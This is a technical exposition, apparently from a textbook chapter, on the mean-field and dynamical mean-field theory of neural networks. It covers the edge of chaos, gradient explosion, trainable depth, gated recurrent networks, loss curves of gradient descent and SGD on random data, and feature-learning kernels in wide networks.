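| 2.50 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 0.33 | 10.6 |

Both phases lose information about the inputs. In the ordered phase, all inputs end up in the same state. In the chaotic phase of this example, every pair ends up with a correlation of 0.33, however similar the two inputs were. At the edge, the difference shrinks only as a power law, $1-c_l \approx 7.5/l$, in deep layers. Two inputs with an initial correlation of 0.6 have a correlation of about 0.93 after 100 layers. At $g^2 = 1$, the difference after the same number of layers would be less than one part in a billion.

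Poole and colleagues mainly studied how complicated a function a random network can compute. They sent a circle of inputs through random networks with 1,000 neurons per layer. In the chaotic phase, the length of the resulting curve grows by a factor of $\sqrt\chi$ per layer. A linear map would flatten the curve as it stretched it, but the nonlinearity keeps adding bends, so the total bending grows exponentially with depth. With one hidden layer, the length can grow at most as the square root of the width. The networks were untrained, so the result describes which functions are typical at initialization, not which ones a network can learn.

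### Why gradients explode or vanish

Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, the derivative of the error $E$ with respect to that weight. Backpropagation calculates the gradients from the last layer to the first. With $\delta_i^l = \partial E/\partial x_i^l$, the chain rule gives

$$\delta_i^l = \phi'(x_i^l)\sum_j J_{ji}^{l+1}\,\delta_j^{l+1}.$$

In layers of equal width, the squared weights in the sum add up to about $g^2$, and the slope contributes $\langle\phi'^2\rangle$. Squaring and averaging therefore gives

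$$\big\langle(\delta^l)^2\big\rangle = \chi\,\big\langle(\delta^{l+1})^2\big\rangle.$$

The same $\chi$ appears because each layer multiplies a small forward perturbation by a matrix and the backward gradient by the transpose of that matrix. Over 100 layers in the example above, the mean squared gradient shrinks by a factor of about $10^{10}$ at $g^2 = 1$ and grows by a factor of more than three million at $g^2 = 2.5$.

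Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) derived this relation in *Deep Information Propagation* by treating the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. To check the approximation, they measured gradients in random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons. The gradients grew or shrank exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at rates close to those predicted except near the edge of chaos, where finite width mattered.

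On the chaotic side, gradients explode and also become less correlated across inputs. The average product of the $\delta$'s for two different inputs is multiplied by $g^2\langle\phi'(x_a)\phi'(x_b)\rangle$ per layer, which is 0.91 at $g^2 = 2.5$, while their mean squares grow by a factor of 1.16. After 20 layers, their correlation has fallen to less than 1 percent of its initial value, and rescaling the gradients does not restore it.

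### Which depths are trainable

Schoenholz and colleagues reasoned that a network can learn only if differences between inputs reach its last layer and consistent gradients reach its first. Both conditions involve $\xi$. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers, with $\phi = \tanh$, $g^2$ between 1 and 4 and $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$, on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories). The networks could fit the training data up to a depth of about $6\xi$, where the differences have shrunk by a factor of $e^6 \approx 400$. The limit was similar for both datasets and for the two training algorithms tested, but the researchers had no explanation for the factor of six. Test accuracy was 98 percent on MNIST but 55 percent on CIFAR-10, so a trainable network did not necessarily generalize well.

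Dropout, which silences a random subset of neurons during training, made it possible to separate the two depth scales. It silences different neurons for two copies of the same input, so $c = 1$ is no longer a fixed point and $\xi$ is finite at every gain, but the size of the gradients can still remain stable across layers. The trainable depth followed $\xi$ rather than the gradient size, and silencing just 1 percent of the neurons limited it to about 100 layers. *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks* (2019) later found a more precise empirical rule for the maximum depth with dropout.

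### Reusing the same weights

In a recurrent network, one matrix $J$ acts at every step. Without a leak, and with independent weights, the covariance of a neuron's states at two times is

$$\langle x(t)\,x(s)\rangle = g^2\,\langle\phi(x(t-1))\,\phi(x(s-1))\rangle + \langle b(t)\,b(s)\rangle.$$

For $t = s$, the right-hand side contains only averages at equal times, so the variance follows the same map as in a deep network, as does the correlation between two inputs. In *Lecture notes*, Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) conclude that infinitely wide deep and recurrent networks have the same output statistics at initialization if the input arrives only at the first step and the readout uses only the last step.

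Deep and recurrent networks can differ in their correlations between steps $t \neq s$. With fresh weights and biases in every layer, the states of different layers are uncorrelated. With tied weights (the same at every step), this remains true only if $\phi$ is odd and the biases are fresh at every step. The initial state is then independent of $J$ and uncorrelated with the next one. For an odd $\phi$, uncorrelated Gaussian states have uncorrelated outputs, so the argument repeats at every later step. ReLU, which equals $x$ for positive $x$ and zero otherwise, has a positive average output, so correlations between steps appear immediately. Biases that stay constant over time also produce them. In simulations of ReLU networks with 2,000 neurons per layer, Helias and colleagues found these correlations in the recurrent networks, while the variance at each step matched that of deep networks.

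Tying the weights changes the single-input variance if a neuron's new state includes part of its old one. With a leak and a time step $h$, the update is $x(t+h) = (1-h)\,x(t) + h\,\eta(t)$, and the variance depends on the correlation between $x(t)$ and $\eta(t)$. If the weights were redrawn at every step, this correlation would be zero and the variance would settle at $\frac{h}{2-h}\,g^2C$, where $C$ is the mean squared output. At $h = 0.1$ that is about 5 percent of $g^2C$, whereas with tied weights the variance at a fixed point is $g^2C$. Redrawn weights therefore cannot replace tied ones in the standard network. They also fail when $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$ are correlated, because the memory term requires a signal to return through the same pair of connections.

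Chen, Pennington and Schoenholz (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of RNNs*, nevertheless used fresh weights at each time step to approximate recurrent networks that receive input at every step. In their simulations, the approximation changed the numerical values but not the qualitative behavior. If two input sequences keep differing, the network states they produce can never become identical, so the edge of chaos disappears, as it does with dropout, and the network's memory is limited at every gain.

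### Gates and long timescales

The recurrent networks that machine learning uses most successfully contain gates, variables between 0 and 1 that multiply other signals. Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2020), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, added two gates to every neuron of the standard network:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sigma_z(z_i)\Big[-x_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\,\phi(x_j)\,\sigma_r(r_j)\Big].$$

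The update gate $\sigma_z$ sets how fast a neuron changes, and the output gate $\sigma_r$ scales what it sends to others. Each gate has the form $\sigma(y) = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha y})$, where $\alpha$ is its sharpness. The variables $z_i$ and $r_i$ are leaky sums of the network's outputs, with their own random weights of variance $1/N$ and time constants $\tau_z$ and $\tau_r$.

Averaging over the three weight matrices gives three coupled equations for one neuron:

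$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma_z(z)\,(-x+\eta_x), \qquad \tau_z\frac{dz}{dt} = -z+\eta_z, \qquad \tau_r\frac{dr}{dt} = -r+\eta_r.$$

The noises are independent. Both $\eta_z$ and $\eta_r$ have covariance $C$, while the covariance of $\eta_x$ is $g^2$ times the autocorrelation of the gated output $\phi(x)\,\sigma_r(r)$. $z$ and $r$ are Gaussian, but $x$ is not, because a fluctuating gate multiplies its input. The method of a particle in a potential therefore fails in general, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues solved the equations by sampling noise trajectories. The results agreed well with simulations of 5,000 neurons.

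Long timescales arise when the update gates are sharp. In the limit of infinite sharpness, each gate is either open or closed, and a neuron with a closed gate holds its state. A perturbation of such a neuron neither grows nor decays, which gives the linearized equation one zero eigenvalue per closed gate. Only the open neurons can amplify perturbations among themselves. If half of the gates are open and the output gates stay at one half, a fixed point becomes unstable when

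$$\frac{g^2\langle\phi'^2\rangle}{4} > 2,$$

instead of when the left-hand side exceeds 1. For gains between 2 and about 6.2, a network that would be chaotic with ordinary gates is then marginally stable: some perturbations persist and none grow.

This allows the network to store an input without precise tuning of its weights. Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated a network with $g = 3$ and update gates of high but finite sharpness. When they applied an input for 10 time units along a slow direction, the network retained a trace of it for much longer than a neuron's time constant. Inputs along other directions decayed quickly. The memory is eventually lost because the state is still slightly unstable at finite sharpness. A brief positive input to the update gates can also erase the memory. It opens more of the gates, which can make the network chaotic and scramble its state.

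### How the output gate changes the onset of chaos

In the silent state, all output gates equal one half, so the effective gain is $g/2$ and the state becomes unstable at $g = 2$. The update gate does not affect this threshold because it only changes the speed of the dynamics. The output gate can make the onset of chaos abrupt because activity pushes some gates above one half and others below it. This raises their mean square above $1/4$, and the extra gain can sustain activity that would otherwise die out.

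To see when this happens, suppose that the update gates are constant and expand the equations for small activity. A static solution with variance $\Delta_0$ requires

$$1 \approx \frac{g^2}{4}\left[1 + \Big(\frac{\alpha_r^2}{4}-2\Big)\Delta_0\right].$$

The $-2$ comes from saturation and the other term from the gates. If the sharpness $\alpha_r$ of the output gates exceeds $\sqrt8 \approx 2.8$, the bracket is larger than one, so static solutions exist below $g = 2$. For the decaying autocorrelation of a chaotic state, $\alpha_r^2/4$ becomes $\alpha_r^2/6$, and the threshold rises to $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$ because the gates of a fluctuating network lose their correlation over time, while those at a fixed point do not. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found these thresholds for $g$ close to 2. At lower gains the gates have to be sharper, and below $g = \sqrt{8/3} \approx 1.63$ no sharpness is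 enough for chaos.

Between the two thresholds, the network has exponentially many unstable fixed points but no lasting chaos. At the second threshold, the largest Lyapunov exponent jumps from negative to positive, and above it chaos coexists with the stable silent state. In a finite network, the chaos dies out after a time that increases with $N$. Krishnamurthy and colleagues considered both effects specific to gating, but Pazó later found the abrupt transition to chaos in networks without gates, and Stubenrauch and colleagues found many fixed points without chaos in such networks too.

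The output gate also explains how input can cause chaos. Near the abrupt transition, a constant random input to a silent network activates the neurons, which spreads out their gate values and raises the effective gain. In simulations, such input made a stable network strongly chaotic. The same kind of input stabilized a network that was already chaotic at $g = 3$, as input usually does in networks without gates.

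### What became of the initialization rules

The condition $\chi = 1$ keeps the average squared size of a perturbation constant, but perturbations can still grow in some directions and shrink in others. Dynamical isometry is a stricter condition, under which the network roughly preserves the length of a small perturbation in every direction. Chen and colleagues report that feedforward networks with this property train orders of magnitude faster than others. They found that an ordinary recurrent network achieves isometry only with orthogonal weights, which preserve lengths exactly, and only on the line between order and chaos. A network with a simple update gate achieves it over a much larger range of parameters, which may be one reason gated networks are easier to train.

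The location of the edge also depends on width. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) shows that in a finite network it lies at a larger weight variance than mean-field theory predicts. Each layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by a slightly random factor. Factors of 1.1 and 0.9 average to one, but their product is 0.99, so a typical distance shrinks even where the average factor is one. According to the same paper, initialization at the edge makes very deep networks trainable without the usual normalization layers or skip connections. However, it preserves distances exactly only if the network is linear, so choosing a point on the edge means compromising between nonlinearity and signal propagation.

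Initialization is now one part of a broader theory of training settings. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples the step size and μP, a set of rules for scaling a network's settings with its width. Choosing these requires a theory of how the weights change during training.

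## Gradient descent on random data

The cavity argument for an untrained network, whose activity changes while its weights stay fixed, also applies to learning if the training examples come from a random distribution. The examples stay fixed while the weights change, so they are a form of quenched disorder. Trainable weights take the place of neurons, and training time takes the place of time.

### One weight and one example

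The simplest case is linear regression. There are $P$ training examples with $D$ inputs each, and both numbers go to infinity with $P = \alpha D$. The inputs $X_{\mu i}$ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The label of example $\mu$ is

$$y_\mu = \frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{i=1}^D \beta_i X_{\mu i} + \varepsilon_\mu,$$

where the target weights $\beta_i$ have mean square 1 and the label noise $\varepsilon_\mu$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The model predicts labels with the same formula, without the noise and with trainable weights $w_i$ that start at zero. Let $h_i = \beta_i - w_i$ be the error of a weight and $e_\mu$ the error on an example. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, then gives

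$$\frac{dh_i}{dt} = -\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt D}\sum_\mu X_{\mu i}\,e_\mu, \qquad e_\mu = \frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_i X_{\mu i}\,h_i + \varepsilon_\mu.$$

Bordelon and Pehlevan add one weight to this system and then one example. An error in weight $i$ changes $e_\mu$ through $X_{\mu i}$ and returns to weight $i$ through the same $X_{\mu i}$. Each such loop contributes $X_{\mu i}^2$, which is never negative, so memory terms remain, as they do in a network with symmetric weights. The effective equations for one weight and one example are

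$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \eta_h(t) - \int_0^t R_e(t,s)\,h(s)\,ds, \qquad \langle\eta_h(t)\eta_h(s)\rangle = \frac1\alpha\,C_e(t,s),$$

$$e(t) = \eta_e(t) + \varepsilon - \frac1\alpha\int_0^t R_h(t,s)\,e(s)\,ds, \qquad \langle\eta_e(t)\eta_e(s)\rangle = C_h(t,s).$$

Here $C_h$ and $C_e$ are the autocorrelations of the weight errors and the example errors, and $R_h$ and $R_e$ are their average responses to a small perturbation.

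The memory term in the equation for $h$ is the useful part of the gradient, because a wrong weight causes errors on the examples and these errors correct the weight. The noise $\eta_h$ comes from label noise and from the errors of all the other weights, which a finite dataset cannot fully separate from this one. The noise vanishes when $\alpha$ is very large, and $h$ then decays as $e^{-t}$.

In the equation for $e$, the memory term describes how training on an example reduces the error on that same example. A new example has no such term because the weights were not trained on it. Its error is $\eta_e + \varepsilon$, so the test loss is $C_h(t,t) + \sigma^2$, while the training loss is $C_e(t,t)$.

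### From the response function to the loss curve

The response functions depend only on the time difference, so a Laplace transform solves for them. With $G(z) = \int_0^\infty e^{-z\tau}R_h(\tau)\,d\tau$, eliminating $R_e$ leaves

$$zG = 1 - \frac{G}{1+G/\alpha}.$$

This is a quadratic equation for $G$. The weight errors evolve with the matrix $M = X^{\mathsf T}X/P$, so $R_h(\tau)$ is also the average of $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ over its eigenvalues $\lambda$. Reading off their density from $G$, as in the derivation of the semicircle law, gives the Marchenko–Pastur law:

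$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\alpha}{2\pi\lambda}\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \Big(1\pm\frac{1}{\sqrt\alpha}\Big)^2.$$

(Bordelon and Pehlevan's printed formula lacks the factor $\alpha$, without which the density does not integrate to one.) If $\alpha < 1$, there are fewer examples than weights, so a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the eigenvalues is also exactly zero. Training never changes the weights along the corresponding eigenvectors.

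For $\alpha = 2$, the eigenvalues lie between 0.086 and 2.91. The fastest direction has a time constant of 0.34 and the slowest one of about 12. Adding up the contributions of all directions gives the test loss:

$$L(t) = \sigma^2 + \int\rho(\lambda)\left[e^{-2\lambda t} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha}\,\frac{(1-e^{-\lambda t})^2}{\lambda}\right]d\lambda.$$

The first term in the brackets is what the model has yet to learn, and its integral is $R_h(2t)$. The second term is label noise that the model has fitted, which can also be written in terms of the response function as $\frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha}\int_0^t[R_h(s)-R_h(2s)]\,ds$. The table gives $L(t)-\sigma^2$, the part of the test loss that better weights could remove, for $\alpha = 2$.

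| Training time $t$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | $\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label noise | 1 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.03 | <0.001 | 0 |
| $\sigma^2 = 1$ | 1 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 1 |

With noise, the loss is lowest near $t = 1.25$, and training to the end leaves the model no better than it was with all weights at zero. By then the training loss has fallen to 0.5, while the full test loss is 2. Most of the error from noise comes from directions with small eigenvalues. The model learns them last, and the factor $1/\lambda$ amplifies their noise.

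For $\alpha > 1$, the final value of $L-\sigma^2$ is $\sigma^2/(\alpha-1)$, which is $10\,\sigma^2$ at $\alpha = 1.1$ and diverges at $\alpha = 1$, where the smallest eigenvalues reach zero. For $\alpha < 1$, it is $1-\alpha+\sigma^2\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 1/2$ without label noise, this is 0.5, and half of it is variance, the part that depends on which examples are in the dataset. Averaging the weights of many models, each trained on its own dataset, would lower the loss to 0.25. In the effective equation, averaging the weights corresponds to averaging $h$ over the noise $\eta_h$ before squaring $h$.

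### When the test loss rises without label noise

Without label noise, the test loss in linear regression can only fall. This changes in a random-feature model, the feedforward counterpart of a reservoir: the inputs pass through a fixed random matrix $A$ with $N$ rows, and training changes only the readout. Let $h$ now be the difference between the target weights and the weights that the whole model effectively applies to the inputs. In suitable units of time it obeys

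$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -FG\,h, \qquad F = \frac{A^{\mathsf T}A}{N}, \qquad G = \frac{X^{\mathsf T}X}{P}, \qquad \frac{d|h|^2}{dt} = -2\,(Fh)\cdot(Gh).$$

The loss falls as long as the vectors $Fh$ and $Gh$ form an acute angle. The angle is acute at the start of training because $F$ and $G$ are both close to the identity on average, but it can become obtuse later. $F$ is the identity when there are infinitely many features, and $G$ is the identity when there are infinitely many examples, so the loss falls throughout training in either limit.

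All eigenvalues of $FG$ are real and nonnegative, so no component of $h$ along an eigenvector grows. The length of $h$ can still grow, because the eigenvectors are not perpendicular. In two dimensions, suppose that $(1, 0)$ has eigenvalue 0 and $(1, 0.1)$ has eigenvalue 1. The vector $h = (0, 1)$ equals $10\,(1, 0.1) - 10\,(1, 0)$. As the component along $(1, 0.1)$ decays, it stops canceling the other one, and $h$ approaches $(-10, 0)$, which has a hundred times the squared length of the initial vector.

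Let $a$ be the smaller and $b$ the larger of the ratios $P/D$ and $N/D$. If $a < 1$, the final test loss is

$$L(\infty) = \frac{1-a}{1-a/b}.$$

With $P/D = 0.5$ and $N/D = 0.4$, the final test loss is 3, three times the loss before training, even though the labels contain no noise. The features can represent only 40 percent of the target, and the remaining 60 percent acts like label noise. With unlimited features, the final test loss would be 0.5. If $P = N < D$, the test loss grows as $\sqrt t$ while the training loss keeps falling.

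The eigenvalues alone do not determine this behavior. The symmetric matrix $F^{1/2}GF^{1/2}$ has the same eigenvalues as $FG$ and therefore the same response function, but its eigenvectors are perpendicular, so it can never lengthen $h$. Bordelon and Pehlevan compare the two forms when $F$ and $G$ are projections onto random subspaces. For subspaces of dimension $0.5D$ and $0.4D$, $|h|^2/D$ starts at 1 and ends at 2.6 for $FG$ and at 0.6 for the symmetric form. Dynamical mean-field theory uses the noise terms as well as the response function to calculate the loss, which is a correlation function.

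### Stochastic gradient descent

In practice, each training step uses only a small batch of examples. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Its theory is simplest if no example ever returns. Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues (2022), in *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods*, work through a case in which every step uses a completely new dataset. With step size $\gamma$ and a loss $\ell$ that depends on the model's output, one weight then follows

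$$w(t+1) = \big(1-\gamma\alpha\langle\ell''\rangle\big)\,w(t) + \gamma\,u(t),$$

where the noise $u$ is independent from step to step. There is no memory term, because the data that the weight influenced never come back. Memory appears when training uses the same examples again, which is also what allows the training and test losses to separate.

*Dynamical mean-field theory for stochastic gradient descent in Gaussian mixture classification* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) is an early application of the method to SGD and covers training with repeated examples. The inputs form Gaussian clouds, and a single-layer network assigns each cloud to one of two classes. A straight boundary is enough when there are two clouds. The paper also treats three clouds in a row, where the middle one belongs to one class and the outer two to the other, which makes the loss nonconvex.

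Ordinary SGD draws a new batch at every step, so it has no well-defined limit as the steps become infinitely short. Mignacco and colleagues therefore let each example stay in the batch for a while. If 30 percent of the examples are active at a time and an inactive one joins at rate 0.6, an example stays for about 0.7 time units, or three to four of the steps in their simulations. The effective equation for a typical example has a memory term and Gaussian noise, which is correlated between two times through the examples active at both.

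For two clouds, the test error depends only on the overlap $m$ between the weights and the direction that separates the clouds, the mean squared weight $C$ and the width $\sigma_x$ of a cloud:

$$\text{error} = \frac12\,\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma_x\sqrt{2C}}\right).$$

When $m = \sigma_x\sqrt C$, the network misclassifies 16 percent of new examples. At $\alpha = 2$, simulations with only 500 inputs agreed well with the theory. The networks could classify every training example correctly and still make errors on new ones. Smaller batches delayed the point of lowest test error and reduced the error late in training. A penalty on large weights had a similar effect without slowing learning.

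The three-cloud task shows a limitation of taking $D$ to infinity. Reversing the sign of all weights leaves the classifier unchanged, so an infinitely large network that starts with no overlap with the right direction would not find it in finite time. A finite network starts with a small accidental overlap, and Mignacco and colleagues had to put that value into the equations by hand.

In this theory, each batch is a fixed fraction of the dataset, which makes batches much larger than is usual in practice. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, extend the equations to small batches by approximating SGD with a stochastic differential equation. They recover the theory of single-pass SGD, which uses each example once, as a special case. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent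 in multi-index models* (2026) also recovers the single-pass theory, by letting the ratio of examples to inputs go to infinity. It also shows that reusing data changes which targets SGD can learn from a number of examples proportional to $D$. Learning in a single pass depends on how strongly the labels themselves correlate with the hidden direction, but with repeated passes it is enough for some function of the labels to correlate with it.

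### Learning first and overfitting later

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, applied the method to a network that trains both of its layers:

$$f(x) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x).$$

The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, the vectors $w_i$ have length one, and the label is a nonlinear function of a single projection $u\cdot x$, plus noise. To learn the task well, the network has to find the direction $u$. Montanari and Urbani first take $P$ and $D$ to infinity and then make $N$ large with $P/(ND)$ fixed. In their main example this ratio is 0.3, or about three examples for every ten trainable weights.

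They also approximate the error on each example, which is a random function of the weights, by a Gaussian random function with the same mean and covariance. The equations then involve only the readout weight $a$, the overlap of the vectors $w_i$ with $u$, and how similar the $w_i$ are to each other and to their own past values.

If the readout weights start at a size that does not depend on $N$, training has three stages:

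| Training time | Readout weights | Training and test error |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Order 1 | Fall together as the network finds $u$ |
| Between 1 and $N$ | Grow, but stay far below $\sqrt N$ | Training error falls slowly, test error stays roughly constant |
| Order $N$ and later | Reach order $\sqrt N$ | Training error goes to zero, test error rises |

The delay arises because fitting noise requires large readout weights. A theorem of Peter Bartlett bounds the ability of such a network to match random labels by a constant times the average size of $a_i$ times $\sqrt{D/P}$. With $P/(ND)$ fixed, the readout weights therefore have to reach order $\sqrt N$ to fit the noise in the labels. While the network is learning $u$, the finite dataset adds a drift of only about $t/N$ to the readout weights. This drift becomes important when $t$ is of order $N$, so larger networks start to overfit later.

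During overfitting, the overlap of the vectors $w_i$ with $u$ shrinks to order $1/\sqrt N$. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. The final test error is that of a method whose features do not depend on the data, so stopping early preserves this overlap.

If the readout weights start at order $\sqrt N$, the network mostly skips feature learning. It learns the best linear approximation of the target within a time of order $1/N$. The vectors $w_i$ then move a long way, but perpendicular to $u$, so the training error falls while the test error stays the same. If the initial readout weights are above a critical value, the training error reaches zero at this stage. Otherwise the readout weights have to grow first, which again takes a time of order $N$.

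SGD on two-layer networks with 200 inputs followed the predicted curves closely, even though the theory uses a Gaussian approximation and continuous time. Montanari and Urbani also proved, without the Gaussian approximation, that for bounded $\phi$ and small initial readout weights the gap between test and training error is at most of order $(1+t)^2/\sqrt N$. Overfitting therefore cannot begin before a time of order $N^{1/4}$. For 10,000 neurons this guarantees a delay of only about 10 time units, up to constants, whereas the mean-field theory predicts about 10,000. The analysis covers only one hidden direction. With several, the learning time can grow with $\log D$, which the equations do not describe.

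### What mathematicians have proved

The effective equations have a firmer basis for learning algorithms than for the standard recurrent network. Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2021) proved them for gradient flow and discrete-step gradient descent in *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*. According to Gerbelot and colleagues, the proof also shows that the continuous-time equations have exactly one solution. The proof applies to independent inputs whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, but not to random batches.

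Gerbelot and colleagues closed this gap for discrete steps. Their theorem covers SGD, common momentum methods, and gradient descent with added noise, and it allows Gaussian inputs that are correlated with each other. As $D$ grows, the average of any sufficiently regular function of the weights' histories converges to its average in the effective equation.

The proof tracks what each step of the algorithm reveals about the data. After a few steps, the weights depend on the data matrix only through its products with a few known vectors. In all other directions, the matrix is still Gaussian and independent of everything computed so far. The known directions produce the memory terms and the others produce the noise, much as in the cavity argument.

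The theorem assumes that the number of steps and the number of hidden neurons stay fixed as $D$ goes to infinity, and that each batch is a fixed fraction of the data. It therefore supports the type of equations that Montanari and Urbani start from, but not their Gaussian approximation or their analysis of large $N$.

### How much depends on Gaussian data

All these results are open to the objection that images and text do not consist of independent Gaussian numbers. The Gaussian shape matters little, since Celentano, Cheng and Montanari's result also holds for inputs that are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Independence is a stronger assumption, because neighboring pixels, for example, are highly correlated.

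For linear models, the theory can include such correlations. Bordelon and Pehlevan give each principal direction of the data its own effective equation, with its own variance. If the variances fall off as $k^{-b}$ and the target's strength along these directions also follows a power law, the test loss without label noise is roughly

$$L \approx c_t\,t^{-\chi} + c_P\,P^{-b\chi},$$

where $\chi$ describes how quickly the target's strength falls off. Researchers have fitted the same functional form to the losses of large language models. The mean-field limit is no longer exact for such data, but it becomes more accurate as $P$ grows.

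Correlations between pairs of inputs are still not enough to distinguish the classes in many tasks. Suppose the inputs are independent, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the class is the product of three of them. Both classes then have the same mean and covariance. Gaussian models fitted to the two classes would be identical, although a two-layer network can represent the rule exactly. A theory that keeps only means and covariances therefore cannot describe how a network learns such a task.

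The precise numbers are also specific to the model. In linear regression, $X^{\mathsf T}X/P$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, up to a constant. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) points out that the Marchenko–Pastur law holds rigorously only for independent, identically distributed samples, and that in trained networks the bulk of the eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix has a heavier tail. We should therefore not expect the sharp edges at 0.086 and 2.91 in a real network. The mechanisms require much weaker assumptions. If two symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, such as $F$ and $G$, do not commute, the eigenvectors of their product cannot all be perpendicular. Reusing examples creates feedback for any kind of data. The size of these effects on a real dataset has to be measured. For very wide networks,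 theorists can avoid modeling the data by keeping the dataset fixed and treating only the initial weights as random.

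## Feature learning in wide feedforward networks

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, treated the random initial weights as the only quenched disorder and held the $P$ training examples fixed. They let the number of neurons per layer go to infinity and derived equations for a typical neuron in each layer throughout training. The equations contain memory terms because every training step uses the weights forward to compute activations and transposed to compute gradients.

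### The network and its kernels

The network has $L$ hidden layers of $N$ neurons. For example $\mu$, with an input $X_\mu$ of $D$ numbers, the neurons' states (their preactivations) $h^l_\mu$ and the output $f_\mu$ are

$$h^1_\mu = \frac{1}{\sqrt D}W^0X_\mu, \qquad h^{l+1}_\mu = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}W^l\phi(h^l_\mu), \qquad f_\mu = \frac{1}{\gamma_0N}\,w\cdot\phi(h^L_\mu).$$

All weights start as independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, which corresponds to a gain of $g = 1$. The richness parameter $\gamma_0$ scales down the output, so the larger it is, the more the weights have to change to produce an output of a given size.

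Training is gradient flow on the squared error $\frac12\sum_\mu e_\mu^2$, where $e_\mu = y_\mu - f_\mu$ is the difference between label and output. The learning rate is $\gamma_0^2N$, so that the output initially changes at a speed that depends on neither $\gamma_0$ nor $N$. The backpropagated signal $z$ starts at the readout weights, $z^L = w$, and travels down through the transposed matrices:

$$z^l_\mu = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\,(W^l)^{\mathsf T}\big[\phi'(h^{l+1}_\mu)\,z^{l+1}_\mu\big].$$

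The derivative of the output with respect to a neuron's state is then $\phi'(h)z/(\gamma_0N)$, and the weights between hidden layers obey

$$\frac{dW^l_{ij}}{dt} = \frac{\gamma_0}{\sqrt N}\sum_{\alpha=1}^P e_\alpha\,\phi'(h^{l+1}_{i\alpha})\,z^{l+1}_{i\alpha}\,\phi(h^l_{j\alpha}).$$

This resembles Hebbian plasticity, with the backpropagated signal in place of the receiving neuron's output. In a network of width 10,000, each weight changes by about $0.01\,\gamma_0$, compared with an initial size of 1. These small changes add up, as they do in the Hebbian network, and change a neuron's input by an amount of order $\gamma_0$.

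Two population averages per layer describe the network. The feature kernel $\Phi$ measures how similarly a layer represents two examples at two training times, and the gradient kernel $G$ does the same for the backpropagated signals:

$$\Phi^l_{\mu\alpha}(t,s) = \frac1N\sum_i\phi(h^l_{i\mu}(t))\,\phi(h^l_{i\alpha}(s)), \qquad G^l_{\mu\alpha}(t,s) = \frac1N\sum_i\big[\phi'(h^l_{i\mu})z^l_{i\mu}\big](t)\,\big[\phi'(h^l_{i\alpha})z^l_{i\alpha}\big](s).$$

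Together they determine the neural tangent kernel $K$, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018, and with it the output:

$$K_{\mu\alpha}(t) = \sum_{l=0}^{L}G^{l+1}_{\mu\alpha}(t,t)\,\Phi^l_{\mu\alpha}(t,t), \qquad \frac{df_\mu}{dt} = \sum_{\alpha=1}^PK_{\mu\alpha}(t)\,e_\alpha(t).$$

Here $\Phi^0_{\mu\alpha} = X_\mu\cdot X_\alpha/D$ and $G^{L+1} = 1$, and the sum has one term for each layer of weights. The entry $K_{\mu\alpha}$ measures how much an error on training example $\alpha$ changes the prediction for example $\mu$. Since $\mu$ can also be a test example, the same equation describes generalization.

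### One neuron in each layer

When $N$ goes to infinity, the kernels are self-averaging and the neurons of a layer become independent. A typical neuron in layer $l$ obeys

$$h^l_\mu(t) = u^l_\mu(t) + \gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_\alpha\Big[A^{l-1}_{\mu\alpha}(t,s) + e_\alpha(s)\,\Phi^{l-1}_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)\Big]\phi'(h^l_\alpha(s))\,z^l_\alpha(s)\,ds,$$

$$z^l_\mu(t) = r^l_\mu(t) + \gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_\alpha\Big[B^l_{\mu\alpha}(t,s) + e_\alpha(s)\,G^{l+1}_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)\Big]\phi(h^l_\alpha(s))\,ds.$$

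The Gaussian noises $u^l$ and $r^l$ are independent of each other and have covariances $\Phi^{l-1}$ and $G^{l+1}$, respectively. The kernels must in turn equal averages over this noise, which closes the equations.

| Term in $h$ | Term in $z$ | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | $r$ | Random initial weights |
| $e\,\Phi$ | $e\,G$ | Changes that training makes to the weights |
| $A$ | $B$ | Use of the same initial weights in both passes |

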